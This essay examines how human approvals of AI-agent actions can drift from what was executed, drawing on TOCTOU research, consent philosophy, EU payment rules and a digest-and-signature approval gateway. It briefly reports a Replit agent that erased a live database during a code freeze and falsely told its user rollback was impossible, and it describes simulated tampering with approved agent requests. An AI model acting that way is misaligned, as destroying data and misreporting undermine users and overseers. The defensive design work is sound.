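# Approving automated actions: consent to specific content, and approvals that take effect later

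## What can change between an approval and the action it permits?

Many automated systems wait for a person's approval before taking a consequential step. A bank's payment software holds a large transfer until a second employee approves it. A deployment tool waits for a sign-off before it releases new code to customers. Many AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software, also pause for approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual operations while the agent runs. Amazon Web Services recommends this pause only for high-risk operations, and warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp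 approvals".

The approver is the person, or in some systems a second model, who decides whether to allow an action. The approver decides based on a description of the action, and the software acts afterwards, perhaps a second later or perhaps hours later. What the software does can differ from what the approver had in mind. Attackers can exploit this, but it also happens without an attacker.

### The stages of an approval

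In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle complaints. At 10:00 the agent asks to "refund all orders flagged faulty", and the screen shows 12 orders worth 480 euros. The approver says yes at 13:55. At 14:00 the software runs the query for faulty orders again, finds 31 orders worth 1,310 euros, and starts refunding them.

The agent first proposed an action request, which consists of an operation (here, a refund), a target, and any accompanying values. Importantly, the target was a search condition, "flagged faulty", and included no order numbers. Software ran the search once, at 10:00, and used the result to produce the displayed content, meaning what the approver actually had on screen when deciding. After the decision at 13:55, the software carried out the executed action. The effect is the change this made in the world, which here was money back in customers' accounts.

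Delays can occur both before and after approval. In the shop, the longer delay came before. Unless something had refreshed the page, the list was 3 hours and 55 minutes old when the approver accepted it. The action ran five minutes later.

Designers have begun to build these stages explicitly into agent systems. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one such design for businesses. When a call needs approval, the system saves the whole call, including the parameters and the particular records they refer to, and sends a request to the approver. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the saved copy, so the parameters cannot change in the meantime. The agent can work on other tasks while its request is pending, so it may itself change the business's data before the approved call runs.

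*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is eligible to run, whether it has run, whether someone has observed the outcome, and whether the outcome is acceptable. Even after an attempt to run an action, a timeout can leave the software unable to determine whether it took effect.

### Identity, permission and approval

Authentication establishes who someone is. In the shop, the approver authenticates by logging in with a password and a code from her phone. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as the process of proving control of something tied to one's account, such as a password or a cryptographic device.

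Authorisation settles whether something may be done. The same glossary describes it as a decision to grant access, which software usually makes automatically from facts about the person. For example, the shop might have a rule that customer-service managers may issue refunds.

Approval here means a person's acceptance of one particular act. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents, distinguishes it from authorisation. The policy question is "May this actor request this effect?" and the approval question is "Did a human accept this exact effect?" The lecture's example is a program that publishes grades. Policy stops the program if it has no right to publish grades at all, while the approval check stops it if a score or a recipient has changed since the person looked.

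Some frameworks handle the questions in separate, ordered checks. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes checking first whether the rules allow a call, then whether the call already counts as trusted. If either is true, the call runs immediately. All other calls go to a person.

In the refund case, authentication and authorisation could both be flawless, since the right manager logged in and managers may issue refunds to either 12 or 31 customers. But neither check establishes which refunds she approved.

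### Where the mismatch can start

An action can differ from what people thought they approved when the approval screen doesn't show its full effect. On 11 August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. According to the court's findings in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the bank also sent almost $900 million of its own money. It had a "six-eye" procedure, in which three people approve each such transfer. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, a law firm's memo on the case, explains that the payment software sent payments out of the bank by default unless somebody overrode it. BTW Media reports that all three employees believed setting one field would keep the principal, the loan money itself, inside the bank, but the operating instructions called for setting three. The final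 warning didn't include the total or mention that principal would leave the bank.

Nobody altered the request after the final approval, and no relevant circumstances changed. The software followed its settings, which the approvers had misunderstood. They had also misread the instructions, so the screen was not the only cause, but a total more than a hundred times the intended sum would have been hard to overlook if the screen had shown it. For coding agents, *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites Weng's observation that the agent seeking approval also writes the description in the approval dialog.

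A request can also change after it has been displayed correctly. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. The screen shows her a supplier, a quantity and a maximum price, and a face scan confirms who she is. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping destination. The scan still confirms her identity, but she has not seen the changed order. Nobody intends any harm, and the revised spreadsheet may be correct. Resuming from a saved copy of the call, as *Agent-First Tool API* proposes, would catch this, because the copy would not contain the new figures.

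A saved copy of the approved call does not help when the call stays the same but the circumstances change. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an application that has approved an agent to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before the update runs, the vendor is added to a blocklist. The operation, target and values are unchanged, but the update now settles a bill with a supplier the company no longer trusts. An approval is stale when something relevant has changed since it was given. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* points out that a genuine approval can be stale.

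The same invoice can go wrong in other ways. If the reply to a payment request gets lost on the network, the software may send the request again even though the payment went through. Or a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically whenever a record changes, may add a notification that nobody approved. The trigger is a borderline case because it changed the effect of the request only if someone installed it after the approval. If it was already there, the effect was always larger than the approver knew, and the fault lies with the display, as it did at Citibank.

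### Checking at one time and acting at another

Computer security has dealt with this timing problem for decades under the name "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that checks the state of something before using it, when that state can change between the check and the use in a way that invalidates the check. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file. Because both steps identify the file by name, the program may open a different file from the one it checked if the name has come to refer to another file in between.

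In the refund example, the phrase "orders flagged faulty" is like a file name, because it stays the same while the orders it refers to change.

MITRE lists several remedies. The most basic is not to check beforehand at all, since the check gives a false sense of security. A program that does check can lock the resource first, so that nothing can alter it until the use is over. If locking is impossible, the program can shorten the time between the check and the use, which makes the problem less likely but, according to MITRE, does not fix it. The program can also check afterwards whether the action did what it should.

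That last piece of advice doesn't work when the check is a person's approval, because the purpose is to have that check. The other advice is harder to follow too. A program may act a fraction of a second after its check, but a person can take hours to approve an action, and a shop can hardly freeze its order records from 10:00 until the approver is back at her desk. It can limit how long an approval stays valid. It can also revalidate, which means checking just before execution that the action still matches what the approver accepted. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* calls for this recheck to be atomic, meaning that the software uses up the approval and tests its scope in one indivisible step. Otherwise, there is a small gap between the two operations.

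The problem can arise even without a slow human approver. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes it in agents that manage cloud infrastructure, where one component certifies a proposal as safe based on the evidence available at the time and another component executes it later. In between, an unrelated process may change the network rules, replace the access keys or shut down the target machine.

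Agents also run their own checks and then act on them too late. Schneier (2025), in *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes the abstract of *Mind the Gap*, which the researchers describe as the first study of this weakness in agents built on language models. They wrote 66 realistic tasks and tested three countermeasures adapted from older systems. They report a 95% reduction in the attack window, but all three measures together reduced vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12% to 8%. This fits MITRE's warning about merely shortening the interval between check and action. However, the study covers checks made by agents, and the delay after a person's approval is usually much longer.

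### What a judge of the refund would need to know

The story leaves out facts needed to decide whether the approver agreed to 31 refunds. Theories of consent differ on how much a person agrees to by approving a description, but those facts are necessary under any of them.

1. What was on the screen at 13:55? It may have been the sentence and a count, or 12 order numbers with amounts. The page may have refreshed since 10:00. It may or may not have mentioned that the query would run again.
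2. What did the software store as the request? If it stored 12 order numbers and something later replaced them with 31, the request changed after the approval. If it stored the search condition, the request never changed and only its effect grew.
3. When did the additional orders get their flags? Suppose the original 12 are all among the 31, which makes 19 new orders worth 830 euros. If the flags were there by 13:55, the approver decided on a list that was already out of date, and the five minutes afterwards are irrelevant. If they arrived at 13:58, the list was accurate when she accepted it.
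4. Why did they get them? Nineteen more customers with broken kettles are one thing. It is another if a colleague has widened "faulty" to include late deliveries, or if the agent set the flags itself while it was waiting.
5. Are the original 12 in fact among the 31, at the same amounts? The totals do not settle it.
6. How far did the approver's authority go? A manager with a ceiling of 1,000 euros could have approved the refunds on the screen and could not have approved the ones that matched. The shop may, on the other hand, have given a standing permission, an approval in advance for a whole class of actions, that covers any refund for a faulty order.
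7. How many refunds went out? The query matched 31 orders, but some payments may have failed, and a retry may have paid some customers twice.

Information about what changed has to come from somewhere other than the agent. UT Austin's lecture recommends a receipt for each action that records the prior state, the approver's identity, the conditions the software rechecked, and the predicted and observed effects. As a warning, the lecture cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. The agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

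### Digests, signatures and nonces

One standard way to tie an approval to specific content is to use a digest, a short value of fixed length that software computes from data of any length. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different digest, according to one of the definitions in NIST's *message digest* entry. With an approved method, finding two different inputs that share a digest is also infeasible in practice. If the shop's software had computed one digest from the 12 order numbers and amounts at 10:00 and another from the 31 at 14:00, the two would not have matched, and the software could have stopped there.

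A digital signature shows where data came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The signer computes the signature from the data using a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *digital signature* entry adds non-repudiation, which means that signers cannot easily deny later that they signed. A signature is not evidence that the signer read or understood the data. It also does not prevent replay, as NIST notes in its glossary, because a valid signature is still valid when somebody presents it again.

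To prevent an approval from being used twice, the software includes a nonce, which the simplest definition in NIST's *nonce* entry describes as a value "that is used only once". The software puts a fresh nonce into each approval and records the ones it has used, so a second attempt to use the same approval fails. Zhang and colleagues' system marks the approval as used before sending anything irreversible, so that a crash or a lost reply cannot lead to a second payment from the same approval.

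An approval can pass all of these checks even if the set of orders it covers has changed. Suppose the approver signed the sentence "refund all orders flagged faulty". At 14:00 the sentence has the same digest as at 10:00, the signature is valid, and the nonce is unused, but the query now matches 31 orders and the shop pays out 1,310 euros.

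## When does saying yes to a description count as consent to the act?

The shop's manager said yes to a sentence and a list of 12 orders, and the software refunded 31. Whether she consented to the other 19 depends on what consent is and what it covers. The most developed writing on this comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers need people's agreement to operations, drug trials and the use of their tissue.

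It isn't obvious that this writing applies to a refund. Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, where it has its history, but accept that the same idea could cover withdrawing money from a bank account or hiring an agent. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, finds informed consent in buying a train ticket or taking clothes to the cleaners. Unlike a patient deciding about her own body, though, the manager is deciding about the shop's money, so she can consent only to what the shop has authorized her to approve.

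### What informed consent usually requires

Medical writers usually list five elements of informed consent: someone discloses the relevant facts, the patient understands them, she acts voluntarily, she is competent to decide, and she consents. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress. Their list limits disclosure to "material" information and splits the last element into two, deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it.

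Faden and Beauchamp think the five elements describe how institutions ask for consent but are a poor definition of consent itself. A physician who already knows all about a procedure can consent to it without any disclosure. Likewise, a manager who had flagged the 12 orders herself that morning would hardly need a screen describing them. Faden and Beauchamp trace the emphasis on disclosure to medical convention and malpractice law, since courts need a ready way to assess responsibility for an injury.

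On their own definition, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. They require substantial rather than perfect understanding because nobody has perfect understanding.

To authorise an act, a person must understand that she is taking responsibility for it and giving someone else the authority to carry it out. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but hasn't given permission, and Faden and Beauchamp think many patients submit to their doctors in the same way. An approver who clicks yes because the dialog is blocking her work, and who assumes that somebody else has checked the list, may also only be going along.

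### Authorising an act and satisfying the rules

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this meaning of "informed consent" from a second one, in which consent is effective if it satisfies the rules an institution or legal system has set. These rules mostly govern the behaviour of the person asking, because an institution can monitor that more easily than a patient's understanding.

Autonomous consent and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. In one example, a well-informed 19-year-old named Carol agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, after thinking about it for years and talking it over with the transplant team. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect, because the age of consent for surgery in her state is 21. A North Carolina statute allowed the reverse. A signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient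 did not. Even if the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent could still be valid if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

A click on an approval button is effective consent if it comes from the right account and is within the right spending limit, but the click alone shows little about whether the person authorised anything. Hospital staff similarly spoke of "consenting the patient", which meant getting a signature on a form. The three approvals of Citibank's Revlon transfer were also effective in this sense, though none of the approvers understood the payment.

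Faden and Beauchamp argue that institutions should judge their rules by how well they track autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, a set of rules is better if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer consents that aren't autonomous. If the shop made managers type in the total before confirming, that might stop some people who click without reading, but it would also reject a manager who understood everything and mistyped a digit. Faden and Beauchamp decline to name a percentage at which a set of rules becomes acceptable. They allow institutions to weigh cost and delay, but put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from the benchmark.

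*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that a research subject's consent is valid when it represents an autonomous authorisation. O'Neill also thinks autonomy is the wrong justification for consent procedures, since they protect timid and conventional choices just as much as reflective ones. She values consent because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person.

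Faden and Beauchamp's view and O'Neill's agree that an approver hasn't consented to a payment if the screen shows 480 euros while the software prepares to pay 1,310, because she neither understood the payment nor had an honest account of it. They disagree about a bored approver who doesn't read an accurate screen. She lacks the understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require. But nobody has deceived her, and on O'Neill's view a person who decides on limited information, when more was easily available, has judged that she had enough.

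### Consent reaches a description

Parents of children who had died at Alder Hey Hospital in England consented to the removal of tissue, but later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. O'Neill writes that "as a point of logic the parents were right," even though organs consist of tissue.

O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to a proposition describing an act, and only through it to the act. In this respect consenting is like believing or hoping. Someone can believe that the morning train is late without believing that the 8:14 is late, if she doesn't know that the 8:14 is the morning train. Similarly, a person can consent to A without consenting to B even though A entails B, because she may not see the entailment. Her consent also doesn't extend to the effects of what she agreed to. In O'Neill's example, a person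 who consents to a genetic test without having been told, or without having understood, what a positive result would imply has not consented to receiving the bad news.

At 10:00 the descriptions "all orders flagged faulty" and "these 12 orders" picked out exactly the same refunds. The manager may not have noticed that they were two descriptions. By 14:00 they had come apart, and if what she had agreed to was "these 12 orders", the fact that the search still matched the sentence on her screen is no help to the shop. If she had agreed to the sentence, she had still not agreed to "refund these 31 orders for 1,310 euros", which is a more specific proposition and one that nobody had put to her. (Whether software should store the search or the list is a separate design question.)

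A description can also misstate the act from the start, or withhold part of the truth about it. O'Neill holds that consent may then be misdirected and so does not make the act legitimate.

One reply is that people tacitly consent to whatever obviously follows from what they accepted. O'Neill thinks this goes too far, because it could turn every failure to object into consent. People stay silent because they haven't noticed, are idle or cynical, or fear the consequences of objecting. Her point counts against any approval system that treats a missed deadline as a yes.

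O'Neill accepts an awkward consequence of her own view, that people consent to "rather little". Adding detail to the form doesn't solve this, because a description can always grow longer, and patients faced with pages of boxes start ticking them without reading. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. O'Neill recommends a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw consent already given, though she notes that some acts, such as removing an appendix, can't be undone. For the shop, this might mean a short summary that opens into the order list, and a cancel button that works until the money is transferred.

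This helps designers a good deal in deciding how to ask for approval, but it helps less with the 19 extra refunds. A manager who approves "refund all orders flagged faulty" has surely permitted some payments whose order numbers she never read, and an argument that consent never extends beyond its description doesn't identify which ones.

### What fixes how far a yes reaches

Dougherty (2021) addresses this question in *The Scope of Consent*. The scope of a person's consent is the range of actions she permits by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates this with an owner who lets a friend stay in her summer house while she is away. The question is whether her consent also permits him to bring a partner or his dog.

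Perhaps he may bring the dog if the owner meant to allow it. Her intention would then determine what she consented to, whatever she said. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter in Dougherty's book, presents the argument for this view, which is that controlling whether one consents has little value unless one also controls what one consents to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the related claim that consent is a mental attitude that can change what others may do even if the person never expresses it.

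Dougherty, too, once thought that the consenter's intentions determine the scope of consent, but now rejects that view. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a Golden Retriever, and the friend owns a Labrador. It seems the friend may bring the Labrador, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Bromwich's (2023) review of the book, also titled *The Scope of Consent*, describes someone who lends her car only because she wrongly believes it won't start. She said yes without intending that anyone drive it.

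Woodard points out that defenders of the intention view can reply that there was no consent to the Labrador, and that the friend is blameless because he acted on what looked like consent. She also doubts that such contrived stories can settle much, since her own intuitions about them are often unclear.

The scope of consent may instead depend on successful communication, so that an act falls within it if the person receiving consent correctly understands that the giver meant to permit the act. This still requires an intention, so the Labrador is a problem here too. Dougherty also finds it counterintuitive that, on this account, a car's owner who leaves a note saying her friend may borrow it has not consented until he reads the note. Bromwich thinks this may be a strength. If the note falls behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to believe he may take the car, and he could not point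 to the note to justify taking it.

Dougherty's own answer is that evidence fixes the scope. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the "Due Diligence Principle", under which an act falls within someone's consent if and only if three conditions hold:

1. She has given consent and has not revoked it.
2. The available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to this act.
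3. The evidence that the other person would have after making the enquiries he ought to make also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence is reliable, in this sense, if both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the conversation, and what the two people know of each other. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of misinterpreting the consent. Dougherty prefers this account because he thinks consent matters morally as something the receiver can cite to the giver as justification for acting. The receiver can't cite a private thought that he had no way of discovering.

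Critics disagree about what is wrong with Dougherty's principle. Bromwich objects that it depends mostly on the word "reasonably", and Dougherty concedes that this notion does "a lot of heavy lifting". Woodard finds it odd that, on Dougherty's view, a person can't consent by accident but can easily consent to more than she meant.

Ichikawa argues that Dougherty conflates the duty not to act without consent with the duty to check that one has it. In his example, someone asks to use his back yard to meet a few friends. He agrees, but a passing train drowns out the words. Ichikawa thinks that he did consent, and that the other person ought to check before inviting anyone. On Dougherty's principle, he did not consent to the gathering, because the available evidence was too weak. Even more strangely, the principle implies that a doctor could bring a biopsy within the scope of a patient's earlier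 consent just by learning more about how the patient speaks, although the patient had done nothing further.

This seems right, and it matters for software. If the shop pays 31 customers on doubtful evidence and the manager later says she meant all of them, she has no complaint about the money, but the shop was still careless.

An argument from language also gives reason to doubt that intention settles everything. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, argues that consent works like preference. "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until the context supplies what he prefers it to, and consent is likewise always to one option against a set of alternatives. The speaker's intention alone doesn't settle that set, so a person may consent without knowing the full content of her consent. For example, the same yes from a manager can mean different things depending on the buttons she sees. If they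 read "refund now" and "hold until tomorrow", she has chosen a time. If they read "refund these 12" and "refund everything flagged when this runs", she has chosen which orders to include.

### The refund under each account

Suppose that the original 12 orders are among the 31, that the software stored the search rather than the list, and that the shop's rules let a manager approve any stored request. The accounts then give different numbers of approved refunds, depending on what the screen displayed and what the manager had in mind.

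| Screen and manager | Shop's rules | Private intention | Successful communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen lists 12 orders and doesn't mention a second search. She means those 12. | 31 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The screen is the same. She means whatever is faulty when the refunds go out. | 31 | 31 | 31, if running the stored search counts as understanding her | Probably 12 |
| The screen says that the search will run again. She overlooks this and means the 12. | 31 | 12 | 12 | 31, unless the higher total obliged the shop to ask her |

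The first row is the easy case. The rules are the only basis for the extra 19 refunds, and a manager who learned of these refunds would rightly say that nobody had asked her about them.

In the second row, the manager's intention covers all 31 cases, and she is happy with what happened. But the shop had only her click on a list of 12, which is weak support for paying the others unless it knew from past dealings that she always wanted new cases included. Ichikawa's distinction fits here, because the manager consented but the shop should have checked. The communication account is harder to apply to software, a problem its defenders had no reason to consider because they were writing about people. Software has no understanding in the ordinary sense, so someone has to decide what to use in its place, and the stored request is the obvious candidate.

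The last row is the hardest case. The manager had accurate information and made a mistake, much like the owner who pictured the wrong dog. On the evidence account, what the screen showed overrides her private reading. But the total had nearly tripled, and asking her again would have taken a minute. If that was enough to create a duty to ask, the third condition of the principle fails, because asking would have revealed that she meant only the 12. The sources give no figure at which the duty begins. This illustrates Woodard's complaint that the account requires so much judgement about stakes and reasonableness that two careful people may apply it and disagree.

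Even so, evidence is the most useful of these accounts for anyone designing or reviewing approvals. A log can show what was on the screen and what the shop knew, but not what the manager was thinking, and her own report after the money has gone may be inaccurate.

### Mistakes, lies and differences too small to matter

Every description leaves something out, so every executed action differs somehow from what the approver had in mind. Some differences are too small to invalidate her consent, such as the card company's fee on each refund being two cents higher than she supposed. A larger difference, such as a doubled refund bill, might invalidate it.

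Philosophers have debated where to draw this line mostly by discussing lies told to obtain sex. Manson (2017), in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex*, reports a widely held view that lying about which pets one likes does not invalidate consent, but impersonating someone's partner does. Dougherty (2013) disagreed. As Ichikawa describes Dougherty's view, sex is nonconsensual whenever it involves a "dealbreaker", a feature the person's will is opposed to, however trivial others might think it. *Consent and Deception*, a reply, defends the more lenient position that deceptions differ in seriousness and need not seriously undermine consent.

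The dealbreaker view has some appeal for approvals. If a manager will never refund more than 100 euros on a single order, it shouldn't matter whether other managers share that limit. But people also have dealbreakers they never mention, and some are prejudices. Critics thought it implausible that someone could be seriously wronged because a partner kept quiet about ancestry that only a bigot would care about. Dougherty has since dropped the view. Ichikawa argues that the Due Diligence Principle brings back a version of the problem. A foreign-trained doctor working among xenophobic patients would have to find out whether each of them objected to foreign degrees. If she didn't check, the patient's consent wouldn't cover the operation, even if the patient had no such objection.

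In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) focus on what a person consented to rather than whether the consent was valid. They argue that after some deceptions there is valid consent, but not to the act that took place. The conventions of language help to distinguish these deceptions from white lies. Secretly removing a condom, unlike telling a white lie, makes the act a different one from the act agreed to.

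This is a good way to sort the possible causes of the 19 new refunds. If more kettles broke, the orders are faulty in the sense the manager had in mind, and the open question is whether her yes covered later cases. If a colleague widened "faulty" to include late deliveries, the matching word doesn't show that she consented to those refunds. If the agent set the flags itself, the problem is worse, because the shop could hardly justify the refunds to the manager by citing flags made by the system that asked for her approval.

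An approver's honest mistake should be handled differently from a lie told to the approver. O'Neill holds that consent based on ignorance doesn't legitimate an act any more than consent based on deception does. For Dougherty, the approver's private mistake may leave the scope of the consent unchanged, as it did with the Labrador. A shop has some claim to rely on the answer if it showed accurate information, but not if the information was misleading. So when the error is the approver's own, the evidence view gives the fairer result, provided that nobody had reason to suspect the error.

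Laws and regulations call facts "material" when they matter enough to a decision. A 1966 US Food and Drug Administration regulation, quoted by Faden and Beauchamp, required "a fair explanation of all material information" so that a person could decide, with understanding, whether they were willing to receive an experimental drug. Under this wording, a fact is material if it might change the person's decision. The regulation concerns the person's own willingness, whereas the North Carolina statute refers to a reasonable person. Considering the person's own willingness respects unusual priorities but is hard to do in advance, while a reasonable-person standard is predictable but can override what the actual person would have wanted.

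For approvals, a sensible compromise is to count the details that a reasonable person in the approver's job would want to know, plus any limits that this approver has stated. An extra 830 euros on a bill of 480 would count, as would a single refund of 101 euros if the manager has said that 100 is her ceiling. The order in which the refunds go out would not count, nor would her unspoken dislike of customers who leave bad reviews.

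A material omission doesn't always invalidate an approval. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when a person hasn't understood everything the other side ought to have disclosed. A shop might be at fault for leaving a useful fact off the screen and still have had permission to pay. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues, however, that the person must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. So there can be a good deal the manager doesn't know about the refunds, but she must know which ones she is permitting, or at least the rule that will select them.

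### A working test for an informed approval

None of these authors wrote about approval software, and they disagree with one another, so any test that combines their ideas has to choose between them. The test here uses evidence to decide what a yes covers, and treats the duty to check as a separate question.

1. **Did the approval satisfy the rules?** The right person must have given it, within her authority, and it must still have been in force when the action ran. This is Faden and Beauchamp's effective consent.
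2. **Did she authorise anything?** She must have understood in substance what she was permitting, known that she was taking responsibility for it, and been free of control by others. This is their autonomous authorisation.
3. **What description did she accept?** Start from the displayed content, and don't assume that her yes extends to whatever the description entails or causes. This comes from O'Neill, as does the further requirement that she could easily have seen more detail and could have withdrawn while withdrawal was still possible.
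4. **Does the evidence support extending her yes to what was done?** Include what a reasonable enquiry would have turned up. This is Dougherty's principle. Tilton and Ichikawa add a warning about words that have changed their meaning since she read them.
5. **Was any remaining difference material?** The standard of a reasonable person in her position comes from statutes like North Carolina's. The allowance for her stated limits is a modest remnant of Dougherty's abandoned dealbreaker view.
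6. **Did whoever ran the action check when there was room for doubt?** This comes from Ichikawa. A no means that the operator was careless, even if the approver turns out to have consented.

The manager who saw 12 orders read them and had no hint that the search would run again. Her approval passes the first two questions. The description she accepted covers 12 refunds worth 480 euros. Nothing the shop knew supports extending it to 19 more, and the additional 830 euros is a material difference. She gave informed approval for the 12 refunds. For the other 19, the shop had a valid click but still needed to ask her again.

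## How can an approval be tied to exact content?

If someone approves 12 refunds, that approval should not allow a system to issue 31. Banks in the European Union must solve a similar problem when a customer pays online, and several designs for approving AI agents' actions are partly based on their solution.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

When a customer pays online, the bank usually asks for two kinds of proof of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Together they generate an authentication code for the payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) leaves the technology open, so the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature, among other things. Article 5, headed "Dynamic linking", sets four requirements for remote electronic payments:

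1. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and to the payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the screen from alteration throughout the process. Under Article 4, it may accept each code only once.

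Sometimes a customer approves a card payment before the final amount is known. For example, a car hire firm might block 300 euros on the customer's card and later charge less. In such cases, the code must be specific to the amount the customer agreed to have blocked.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. If the shop sent its 12 refunds as a batch, the code would cover 480 euros and 12 customers. But the wording doesn't include the amount each payee gets. If two customers' refunds were swapped by mistake, the total and the payees wouldn't change, so a code that met only the minimum would still be valid. Someone who asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about batches had a more practical worry, that one file might contain thousands of different account numbers. A digest of the whole list, including each amount, deals with both problems.

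The EU is about to replace the law this regulation is based on. Negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council published the agreed text the next day (Dudkowiak, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). Sartor and Orban expected a plenary vote in Parliament and formal adoption to follow, with publication in the second half of 2026 and compliance mandatory from the first half of 2028 (*Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, 2026). Banks must still follow Article 5 until the new rules apply.

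*What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval*, an opinion piece by Gervais, a consultant, argues that the lesson of Article 5 "transfers directly" to agents, although it wasn't written for them. The principle does apply to agents, but the list of fields is specific to payments. An amount and a payee describe most of what matters about a payment. An email has recipients, blind copies, a subject, a body and attachments, and a change to any of them could matter. A general mechanism has to cover every field of whatever the agent proposes.

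### From the request to the execution

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built such a mechanism for agents, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). They don't claim to have invented its parts, several of which appear in earlier designs. ASU centers on a gateway, a program on a separate machine that every consequential action has to pass through. The agent can send requests to the gateway but can't change what the gateway stores.

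Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund 40 euros for a single order, number 2217. The approval then goes through six steps.

1. **The gateway writes the request in a canonical form.** Software can write the same request in many ways, with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version would have a different digest. Fixed rules leave only one way to write it. ASU uses a published standard for this, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. With some fields left out, the refund might become:

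   `{"amount_cents":4000,"currency":"EUR","expires":"2026-10-07T14:30Z","operation":"refund","order":2217,"payee":"ACC-7731"}`

2. **It computes the digest and stores the request.** Say the digest begins with 3fa9 (an invented value, like the account number). The agent gets back only an identifier for the pending approval.

3. **The approver's phone signs.** The gateway sends an approval page to the phone without going through the agent. The page shows the refund and asks the approver to confirm with a passkey, a private key that stays on her device and that she unlocks with, for example, a fingerprint. The signature covers the digest, the approval's identifier and a nonce. It also covers the expiry time, since that is one of the fields in the request.

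4. **The gateway checks the signature** against the approver's public key.

5. **It uses up the approval.** When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.

6. **It executes the stored request.** The agent doesn't need to send the details again.

Suppose the agent does send the details again, but with the payee changed from ACC-7731 to ACC-7737 and the other fields the same. The new digest begins with c07e, which doesn't match 3fa9, so the gateway reports a mismatch and makes no payment. Computing a fresh digest doesn't help the agent, because the approver's signature is valid only for the original refund's digest, and the agent doesn't have the private key needed to sign a new one.

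The comparison and the stored copy protect against the same error in different ways. The approved version runs from the stored copy when the agent returns only the identifier, so there is no second version to compare. If the agent does send a second version, the comparison shows any change, which the shop would probably want to know about.

Developers can easily build this comparison into one approval screen and forget it in another. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from a web-publishing project, describes software that compared digests when people approved through one screen, while another screen's approval data contained no digest. Putting the check in a gateway that every action must pass through, rather than in the screens, avoids this problem.

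Kodathala and colleagues tested what binding contributes by simulating four attacks that start after a person has approved an action, such as changing the arguments or reusing an old approval. When the approval named only the agent's run or session, all four attacks succeeded in every trial. None succeeded against ASU. As the researchers note, this result is expected, because a system that compares every argument will detect when one has changed.

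The experiment gave less support for using a separate phone. ASU did no better than a trustworthy confirmation screen on the agent's own machine in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because of how ASU handles standing permissions. However, the simulated attacker never controlled that machine's display, so the experiment couldn't have shown much benefit from moving the confirmation screen to a phone. A phone still makes sense if the agent's machine may be compromised, or if the shop may later have to prove to an outsider who approved what.

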